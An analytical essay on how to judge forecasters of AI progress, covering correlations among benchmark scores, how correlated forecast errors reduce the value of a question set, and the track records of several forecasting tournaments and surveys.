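Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Principal component analysis measures this by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible. If this sum, called the first component, explains most of that variation, one number per model is enough to predict most of its scores.

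*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This supports the idea that scaling is a shared driver of scores across benchmarks, although some families gained more capability than others from the same compute.

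Three other papers report similar results on different sets of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers widely used benchmarks, *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative tasks such as writing stories, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers well-known tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor |
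|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages depend on the number of benchmarks as well as the correlations between them. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component explains [1 + (K − 1)r]/K of the variance. Krakauer's 90% with five benchmarks corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88, and the 81.5% for six areas of creativity corresponds to 0.78. With few benchmarks, the percentage can look high even when the correlations are modest. For example, four benchmarks with correlations of 0.3 would give almost 50%.

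Epoch AI calculates the correlation between models' ranks on pairs of benchmarks. The median correlation is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Choosing benchmarks from varied subjects therefore reduces the correlation only slightly.

One factor doesn't explain all the variance in benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses only benchmarks created since 2023, the first component explains about half the variance. Models that are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics score high on a second, barely significant component, and Anthropic's Claude models score highest. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variance to one factor and finds up to three factors larger than random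 data would produce.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the largest of these datasets, more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, and found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fitted the data well. But many entries were modified, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. Treating them as independent exaggerates the precision of the results, just as it does to treat 40 forecasting questions about one year as independent.

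### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes direct use of the common factor. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, and also publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method:

Predicted score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

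The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and the slope describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because each benchmark has its own difficulty, the method can compare models that took different tests.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounted for 81% of the variation on average. It also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model can complete at a given success rate. A ministry that asks about the index, the time horizon and several popular benchmarks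 is therefore asking largely about one quantity.

It is less clear why the common factor exists. Epoch AI suggests that models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or many separate abilities that all improve because developers pay for work on each. Claude's uneven profile is weak evidence for the second explanation. The difference matters to the ministry when a laboratory changes its priorities. If abilities are separate, a laboratory that puts its money into coding can produce surprising results on coding benchmarks but not on mathematics benchmarks. Under either explanation, a general fall in investment would slow progress on all benchmarks.

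### Why correlated scores do not settle ρ

All these studies measure how scores vary from one model to another, but the ministry needs to know whether the errors in forecasts made at the same time are correlated. A trend that everyone foresees does not add to that correlation, because it causes no shared error.

Suppose the best scores on two benchmarks each rise by 20 points a year for five years, with unrelated random variation of about 5 points. Over the five years, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.97. But a forecaster who knows the trend will miss only by the random variation, so the forecaster's errors on the two benchmarks are uncorrelated.

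Real data have this problem too. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when they are tested on models from a wide range of dates. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Krakauer notes that early models were bad at everything and late models were good at everything.

Looking at shorter periods removes part of the trend. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from April to September 2024, and 64% among four models from the period after that, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The decline may mean that skills have become less correlated, which would make AI questions more informative, but the samples are small. With only four models, the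 first component has to explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random.

Forecast errors on two benchmarks can also be more correlated than the scores themselves are across models. Suppose Claude models lead in coding and Gemini models lead in understanding images, so the two scores are barely correlated across current models. If every laboratory then adopts the same new training method, the best scores in both areas may exceed forecasts. Most forecasting questions are about the best score by any laboratory, so differences between laboratories matter less than advances they share.

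### Estimating ρ from forecast errors

To estimate ρ properly, researchers would need forecasts on many questions, collected at the start of each of several years. They would divide each error by the uncertainty the forecaster stated, so that a result of 75% against a forecast of 60% ± 10 counts as +1.5. They could then compare how much the errors vary between years with how much they vary within a year. With n questions a year, the usual estimate is:

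ρ = (B − W)/(B + (n − 1)W)

Here W is the variance of the errors within a year, and B is n times the variance of the yearly averages. If the yearly averages differ no more than chance would produce, B is about equal to W and the estimate is close to zero.

The estimate would be very uncertain at first. If three years of 40 questions gave a ρ of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.92, assuming normally distributed errors. With ten years, it would still run from about 0.09 to 0.47. Researchers could get an early estimate from past years by extending each benchmark's trend using only the data available at the time and calculating the errors. That would probably overstate ρ, because a trend line leaves out news that human forecasters would have used. To compare two advisers, the ministry would also have to apply the method to the differences between their scores, which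 can be less correlated than the errors.

Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for AI. The closest substitute is a Metaculus forecast, *How correlated will progress be across subfields of AI* (2021), which covered 2021 to 2025. The median answer was 0.16, with the middle half of the crowd's distribution between 0.05 and 0.31. Only 18 people took part, and the question was about progress in subfields rather than forecast errors, so this is little more than an informed guess.

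There is better evidence that errors can share a direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier study in which both groups expected too little progress on all three benchmarks it covered, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. This could reflect a shared surprise in those years, which raises ρ, or a lasting tendency to be too cautious, which is a lack of skill. But errors don't always share a direction. In the AI 2025 survey, the median forecast was too low on a cybersecurity benchmark and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems.

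### The o3 announcement

A single event can settle several questions at once. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that o3 solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, up from a previous best of about 2%. The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 71.7%, according to Epoch AI. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, a version of o3 using a very large amount of computing power scored 87.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* calls this a "step-function increase" and says that models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%.

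Suppose the ministry had asked at the start of that month whether the best scores would pass 10% on FrontierMath, 65% on SWE-bench Verified and 80% on ARC-AGI by the end of the year. All three questions would have resolved Yes on the same day. An adviser who expected OpenAI to announce a much stronger reasoning model would have answered all three correctly on the basis of a single successful judgement.

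While other measures moved, the best score on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, rose only from 0.60 before the announcement to 0.61 after it. Questions about RE-Bench would therefore have added some independent information to that month's record, even though it also tests AI on technical work.

The date of each forecast also matters when there is a shock like this. The AI 2025 survey updated its reference scores several weeks after it opened, and some respondents seem to have started from the old 55% on SWE-bench Verified instead of the new 71.7%. Respondents who used the new figure had an unearned advantage on several benchmark questions.

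### From a common factor to an effective sample size

Even if the ministry knew the correlation between the surprises in two benchmark scores, it would still have to convert it for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the surprises are normally distributed with correlation r, and each question asks whether a score will exceed its median forecast. Each question then has a 50% chance of resolving Yes, and the chance that both do is:

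1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π)

If r is 0.5, this is one-third instead of the one-quarter expected for independent questions. Subtracting one-quarter gives the covariance, and dividing by the variance of a single outcome, also one-quarter, gives the correlation between the two outcomes:

ρ = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

The value of r depends on how much of the surprise is shared. General capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, may grow faster or slower than expected, and each benchmark score may also differ from what would be expected from that level. The table gives three illustrations for 40 questions, rather than estimates, because nobody has measured how large these two kinds of surprise are.

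| Typical shared surprise, compared with the benchmark's own | r | ρ for yes-or-no outcomes | 40 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.2 | 0.13 | 6.7 |
| Equally large | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.9 |
| Twice as large | 0.8 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

Setting r to 0.73, Epoch AI's median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks, would give about 1.9 questions, but it would wrongly count the foreseeable trend as surprise. Setting r to the Metaculus crowd's 0.16 would give about 8 questions.

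Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That interval describes uncertainty about the average rate. It doesn't measure how much growth varies from year to year, which determines the shared surprise.

Questions on unlikely events are somewhat less correlated, though they are still poor tests of skill. If r is 0.5 and each question has a 10% chance of resolving Yes, ρ falls from 0.33 to about 0.25, and 40 questions are equivalent to about 3.7 independent ones.

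### Which kinds of question have separate drivers

The ministry would gain more by asking about different parts of the AI industry and its effects. The most useful evidence is AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which checks a detailed scenario published in April 2025. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, and OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion several months later than predicted. The measures departed from the scenario in different directions, which suggests that no single driver controlled them all.

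This is only one set of forecasts for one year, so it can't show how closely the measures usually move together. Computing power, revenue and capabilities affect one another. Developers need chips both to train models and to serve customers, and better models attract more customers. A collapse in investment could reduce all three, though perhaps at different times. Revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly businesses adopt AI, which may explain how it can exceed forecasts while a coding benchmark score falls short.

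The case that regulation has a separate driver rests more on reasoning than on data. A law needs legislative time and a majority, which have little to do with next month's benchmark scores. But regulatory questions can share drivers with each other. One election could decide several bills, and one federal law could override rules in many states. Company risk ratings have a similar problem if the ministry asks about several that the same company sets.

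Public opinion probably depends on news coverage, jobs and whatever else worries people that year. In the AI 2025 survey, the median forecast was too high for public concern about technology but too low for AI revenue. Someone who gave higher numbers than the median on both would have done better than the median on revenue but worse on public concern, so the two results would partly cancel when averaged. However, a serious accident involving AI could raise public concern and the chance of new laws together.

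The AI Futures Project's own scoring shows how much the choice of questions matters. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Progress seemed to run at 75% of the scenario's pace when the project averaged all the predictions, but at about 65% when it first combined the predictions within each category, so that computing power counted only once.

Suppose the ministry divides its 40 questions equally between capabilities, computing power, revenue and regulation, and that r is 0.5 within each group and zero between groups. Each group of ten is then worth 2.5 independent questions, and the full list is worth 10, compared with 2.9 for 40 questions about capabilities alone. If r between groups is 0.1, the full list is worth only about 6.8. Even a weak correlation between groups removes much of the benefit, because most pairs of questions on a varied list come from different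 groups.

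## Track records on AI progress questions

Several groups have scored forecasts about AI progress, and the ministry can use their results to judge how much it can learn from its adviser's 40 questions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed a tournament that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. In 2023, Metaculus studied all the resolved AI questions on its site. Epoch AI analysed the AI 2025 survey run by the website AI Digest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity.

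The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts every month from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. The AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, AI 2027.

| Record | Resolved questions | Period | Comparison | Uncertainty given | Direction of errors |
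|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament | 69 of 111 | 2019 to June 2023 | Crowd against a uniform guess | Tests for bias, overall and by subject | None overall; too low on benchmarks, too high on computing power and paper counts |
| Metaculus study | 64 binary, 88 numeric | Up to 2023 | Crowd against uninformed baselines | Simulated and resampled scores | Not tested |
| Existential-risk tournament | 38 of 172, on several subjects | 2022 to 2025 | Experts, superforecasters, the public and simple formulas | Significance tests between groups | Too low on AI, too high on climate technology |
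| AI 2025 survey | 10 of 11 | 2025 | Median against outcome; short against long timelines | 80% intervals from respondents; P = 0.39 between camps | Mixed |
| LEAP | Early results on a few questions | Since mid-2025 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Spread of forecasts | Mostly too low |
| Todd's scoring | 5 of his own LEAP forecasts, plus other people's | 18 months to October 2026 | Forecasts against outcomes so far | His own intervals | Mostly too low |
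| AI 2027 | 15 numeric predictions | 2025 | Actual pace against predicted pace | Range across ways of averaging | Too high |

### The smallest gap each record could detect

Suppose two forecasters had answered every question in one of these records, and their forecasts typically differed by 0.1. The next table shows how large the true gap between their Brier scores would have to be for an 80% chance of detecting it. For simplicity, it treats numeric questions as yes-or-no questions. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.10 between any two questions in a record, which is only a guess.

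| Record | Questions | Detectable gap if independent | Detectable gap if ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament | 69 | 0.034 | 0.094 |
| Metaculus study, binary questions | 64 | 0.035 | 0.095 |
| Existential-risk tournament | 38 | 0.045 | 0.098 |
| AI 2027 | 15 | 0.072 | 0.112 |
| AI 2025 survey | 10 | 0.089 | 0.122 |
| Todd's LEAP forecasts | 5 | 0.125 | 0.148 |

A forecaster who is off by 0.1 on every question scores only 0.01 worse than a perfect one, so no one could reliably tell the two apart from any of these records. The last column somewhat overstates the detectable gap for records that cover several years. If the Metaculus tournament's questions fell evenly into three unrelated years, its detectable gap would be 0.060 instead of 0.094. That is still three times the 0.02 gap between the ministry's adviser and the rival.

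### The two Metaculus records

The tournament's questions had horizons from six months to more than six years. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, and the number of new papers in various fields of machine learning. Prieto checked for bias by finding the percentile of the crowd's probability distribution at which each outcome fell. If the crowd is unbiased and calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly. Prieto found no significant departure from this over all 69 questions.

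The errors on different subjects partly cancelled out. The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and paper counts. The difference between benchmarks and each of the other subjects was significant at the 1% level in one of Prieto's tests, but that test treated questions as independent. Prieto also doubts that some of the questions measured AI progress. For example, several concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations.

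Finding no bias in 69 questions is weak evidence that there was none. If outcomes landed above the crowd's median 60% of the time, a simple count of misses in each direction would detect the bias in only about 30% of 69-question records, even if the questions were independent.

The tournament gives better evidence that the crowd knew something. On Metaculus's log score for numeric questions, where higher is better and a uniform guess gets zero, the crowd averaged 0.70, and half of its scores fell between −0.17 and 1.50. If the scores were roughly normal and independent, that average is more than four standard errors above zero. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.10, it would be only about 1.7 standard errors above zero. The average for all numeric questions on the site was 2.17, so either the crowd was much worse at forecasting AI than other subjects or the AI questions were harder.

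Metaculus published its own study after a critic called the crowd's AI forecasts close to chance. On 64 binary questions, the crowd's median had a Brier score of 0.207. A version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records and makes the result more extreme scored 0.182. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25.

Whether the crowd's score of 0.207 is close to chance depends on the baseline. Suppose the crowd's forecasts were typically 20 percentage points from 50%. If the events were coin tosses, such forecasts would score 0.29 on average, with a standard error of 0.025. The crowd's score is more than three standard errors better than that, so the crowd almost certainly had some information. But it beat a forecaster who always says 50% by only 0.043, or about 1.7 standard errors, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

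Metaculus also simulated how a perfectly calibrated crowd would score on the same questions. It would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the result is compatible with perfect calibration, though also with moderate errors. The simulation resolved each question independently. If the same factors affected several outcomes, the range of possible scores would be wider.

The 88 numeric questions gave a clearer result. Metaculus scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores of every possible threshold question about a quantity. The crowd's median scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a uniform guess. Resampling the questions put the chance of losing this lead below 0.1%. The weighted forecast did slightly worse than the plain median, at 0.103, so which of the two methods did better depended on the type of question.

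### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest recruited the survey's 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were therefore much more optimistic about the pace of AI than most of the public.

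The table shows the survey's seven numeric questions. The starting values for SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and FrontierMath include scores from OpenAI's o3 model. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is a human expert's score. The last column covers respondents who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
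|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
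| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73.0% of 111 |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast, two of them only barely. If the medians were unbiased and the questions independent, at least five would land above the median about 23% of the time. The other three resolved questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, so their outcomes may not be independent. All three resolved Yes, and the median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65% had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

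The median forecast on FrontierMath was excellent partly because of luck. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30% below the outcome for forecasts made before the o3 announcement and about 10% above it for later ones. The overall median of 40% was close to the outcome because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high.

The benchmark scores also depend on who runs the tests and what they test. The starting value for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's evaluation, but the outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%. The final RE-Bench score came from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks other recent models might have done better, and a higher score would have turned an accurate forecast into one that was too low.

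Revenue forecasts had the largest error. The survey's starting value of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion from the correct starting value, but it grew almost fivefold. The outdated figure therefore accounts for only a small part of the error, but every respondent saw it, so recruiting more people would not have averaged that part away.

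### More respondents or more questions

Averaged over the seven questions, about 77% of the survey's intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. On revenue, only 57.7% of 111 intervals did, which would be almost six standard errors below 80% if each interval counted as a separate test.

There was only one revenue outcome, though. If all 111 respondents had given the same, perfectly calibrated interval, it would have contained the outcome for everyone or for nobody, with a one in five chance of a 0% result. Real respondents gave different intervals, so the results fall between these extremes, but calibration still has to be judged over many questions, and the survey has only seven.

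The same problem affects the comparison between people with short and long timelines. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the five benchmarks, and those who expected them later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. The difference was not significant (P = 0.39), and the P value implies a standard error of about 0.085 and a 95% interval of about −0.09 to 0.24 for the difference.

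This interval describes what might have happened if different people from the same two camps had filled in the survey. It doesn't describe what might have happened with different benchmarks or in a different year. The full variance of a gap between two camps has three parts:

Variance of the gap = a/M + b/(N × T) + c/T

M is the number of respondents in each camp, N is the number of questions per year and T is the number of years. The constants a, b and c measure how much the gap varies between respondents, questions and years. Quadrupling the number of respondents cuts the first part to a quarter of its size and leaves the other two unchanged. The t-test across respondents measures only the first part.

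Suppose one camp of 10,000 people had expected 45% on FrontierMath and another camp of 10,000 had expected 35%, with some variation within each. The outcome was 40.7%, which is closer to 45%, so the first camp would score significantly better in a test across respondents. At 39%, the second camp would have scored significantly better. Because a difference of 1.7 percentage points on one benchmark would reverse the result, the test provides little evidence about which camp understands AI.

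How accurate a forecast looks also depends on the date at which it is scored. An Epoch AI researcher wrote in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and thought in hindsight that even 75% had been a reasonable forecast. In the survey's record, such forecasts are large misses. By September 2026, according to Todd, the best score was 94%. People who expected very fast progress in mathematics were wrong about December 2025 but closer to the truth about the following nine months.

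The survey therefore provides no good evidence that either camp forecasts AI better, but it also doesn't show that they are equally good. Repeating the survey is the only way to reduce the third part of the variance, and AI Digest has since run one for 2026.

### The existential-risk tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI outcomes that occurred.

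| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence for the experts. But all four concern what language models can do, and both groups made their forecasts before or soon after ChatGPT came out. If one surprise about the pace of progress caused all four results, the evidence is closer to that from a single result, which favours the experts by a factor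 of two to four.

Over all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappears. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not significant. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. For example, they thought machines would capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but machines captured only 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect too little technological change can't explain both kinds of error.

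The tournament could easily detect a large difference in skill. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. On average, individual participants did not beat either a formula that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. The median of all their forecasts did better. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

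The no-change formula did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that such a record can be misleading. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, then until the first one happens, someone who always says 0% will score better than someone who correctly says 2%. There is an 82% chance that no catastrophe will have happened after ten years.

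The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views on the chance of disasters by 2100. Noise in the scores makes any real link look weaker, so the ministry can't conclude from this that a good short-term record provides no guidance on long-term risks. If participants were much closer in skill than the Good Judgment volunteers, about a quarter of the variation in their scores over 40 questions might reflect lasting skill. A true correlation of 0.4 between skill and beliefs would then appear as about 0.2, which is about the smallest correlation the comparison could reliably detect with 169 participants.

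### LEAP and Todd's scoring

LEAP should eventually provide a much better record, because the same people answer new questions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that about half the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Because the experts disagree so much, their records should turn out quite different, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters.

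In the early results, most forecasts were too low. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

That miss looks less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post noted that the set contained only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, or 33%. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. The standard error on the 33% score is about 12 percentage points. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, perhaps for a different set of problems. The median forecast was too low on either figure, but the size of the error depends on which one the ministry uses.

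Todd's forecasts on the panel show how one judgement can affect several questions. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026. Both figures were higher than most panelists' forecasts, and AI had passed them a year early. The other three measures he forecast, which were AI companies' revenue, the share of work tasks done with AI and the length of software tasks that AI can complete, are still within the ranges he gave, though his revenue forecast may prove too high.

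He attributes many of his early errors to misjudging the pace of AI progress. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the older trend, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. His misses on mathematics and coding therefore partly reflect a single error about pace, as in the fast-year example, and don't show that he understands mathematics benchmarks less well than revenue.

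Todd finds that most of the groups he checked underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

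The main exception was leaders of AI companies, who expected slightly too much. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

### Whether repeated misses show a bias

Repeated misses in the same direction suggest a real bias. Suppose forecasters give a median for AI progress each year, and the outcome is equally likely to land on either side of it. The chance that the forecasts miss in the same direction in all of five independent years is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. Each year counts only once, so benchmarks moving together within a year don't affect the calculation.

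One in 16 is about 6%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. A sixth low forecast in a row would bring it to 3%. The ministry can also combine the pattern with its initial view. If it first gave a 20% chance that forecasters were biased, meaning that they expect too little progress in 80% of years, five low forecasts in a row would raise this to 72%. If it had started at 50%, the chance would rise to 91%.

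A count of directions also ignores the size of the misses. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected a FrontierMath score of 32%, but it reached 94%. Five large underestimates would have the same P value as five tiny ones, but the large ones would matter more to a ministry that relies on such forecasts.

#### Are the years independent?

Critics can reply that a boom in AI may last several years. If each year's forecast has a 75% chance of missing in the same direction as the year before, five years in a row will miss in the same direction 32% of the time, compared with 6% if that chance is 50%.

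This reply is strong when the forecasts overlap. A forecaster who drew a slightly too flat trend line in 2022 could miss every year until 2027 because of that one mistake. The existential-risk tournament's AI forecasts all date from the same year, so its results in 2024 and 2025 are not separate tests.

The reply is much weaker when people make a new forecast each January. They know the previous year's result, so a good forecaster will have raised the next median to allow for the boom. The new outcome should then have an even chance of being above or below that median, whatever happened earlier. Forecasters who keep missing low after seeing each result are biased, because they are updating too slowly.

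There is some evidence that forecasters update slowly. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores its author's mid-January forecasts, and the one on the length of software tasks looked clearly too conservative by early March. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, and AI reached that in April.

The records cover roughly three separate stretches, rather than five years of new forecasts that all missed low. These are the tournament forecasts from 2022, the survey for 2025 and the LEAP forecasts for 2026. In 2025, the survey's respondents were nearly right on two benchmarks and too high on a third. Even if the forecasts had missed low in all three stretches, three misses in the same direction would have a 1 in 4 chance of happening without bias. Earlier results don't show the pattern either. Prieto mentions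 a 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

#### Are the forecasters different people?

Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected too little progress on several LEAP questions. Their errors are not three independent pieces of evidence of a bias, because the groups answered in the same months, read much of the same news and were scored against the same outcomes. Todd's scoring also draws on LEAP, so the two records overlap. Epoch AI wrote its analysis of the 2025 survey with the AI Futures Project, whose own predictions are in another row of the table.

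Using the same forecasters again helps if the ministry wants to know whether those particular people are biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that LEAP's repeated surveys may help to separate real updating from noise and show who updates best. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters the same question about AI's long-term impact twice, nine months apart, the average rating rose in both groups, but about twice as much among superforecasters, who had started lower. If the superforecasters have corrected part of their error, their past errors are a poor guide to the accuracy of their next forecasts.

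The results may not apply to other forecasters. Sempere notes that Samotsvety, his own forecasting group, expected more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters the institute chose for its tournament. Other skilled forecasters could have missed by less.

#### Who chose the records?

People are more likely to score old forecasts when something surprising has happened. Planned Obsolescence revisited ten predictions after AI proved dozens of obscure theorems and one of the predictions seemed to have failed, though the failure was less clear on a closer look. Checking forecasts early can also favour forecasters who expected events to happen, as in the earlier ten-year example.

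A different selection of predictions can reverse the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026, it had settled five of 11 and marked four as misses, all of which overestimated AI progress. One was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Prominent predictions are usually bold, so this record, like a list of surprising breakthroughs, is weak evidence about typical forecasters.

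The AI Futures Project also expected faster progress than occurred, though in July 2026 it raised its estimate of the actual pace from about 65% to about 75% of the pace in its scenario. The result depends on which of the project's forecasts is used. Progress on the length of coding tasks AI can complete was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the project's model, but at 66% of the pace on a graph that the project had published with an error.

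A streak is easier to find if the subject is chosen after seeing the results. Suppose an analyst has five years of unbiased forecasts on four unrelated subjects, such as benchmarks, revenue, regulation and public opinion. The chance that at least one subject shows five misses in the same direction is about 23%, almost four times the chance for a single subject chosen in advance.

The evidence of bias is strongest for benchmarks, because the misses appear in the Metaculus tournament, the existential-risk tournament and LEAP. The ministry has good reason to suspect that many experts and superforecasters have underestimated progress on them. It has less reason to apply the same correction to computing power or public concern, where forecasts have been too high, or to people who already expect very fast progress.

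To test the suspicion fairly, the ministry would have to set the list of questions before the results come in. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts in advance, including one that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work. The same people choose and grade the predictions, but they can't drop failed ones without readers noticing.
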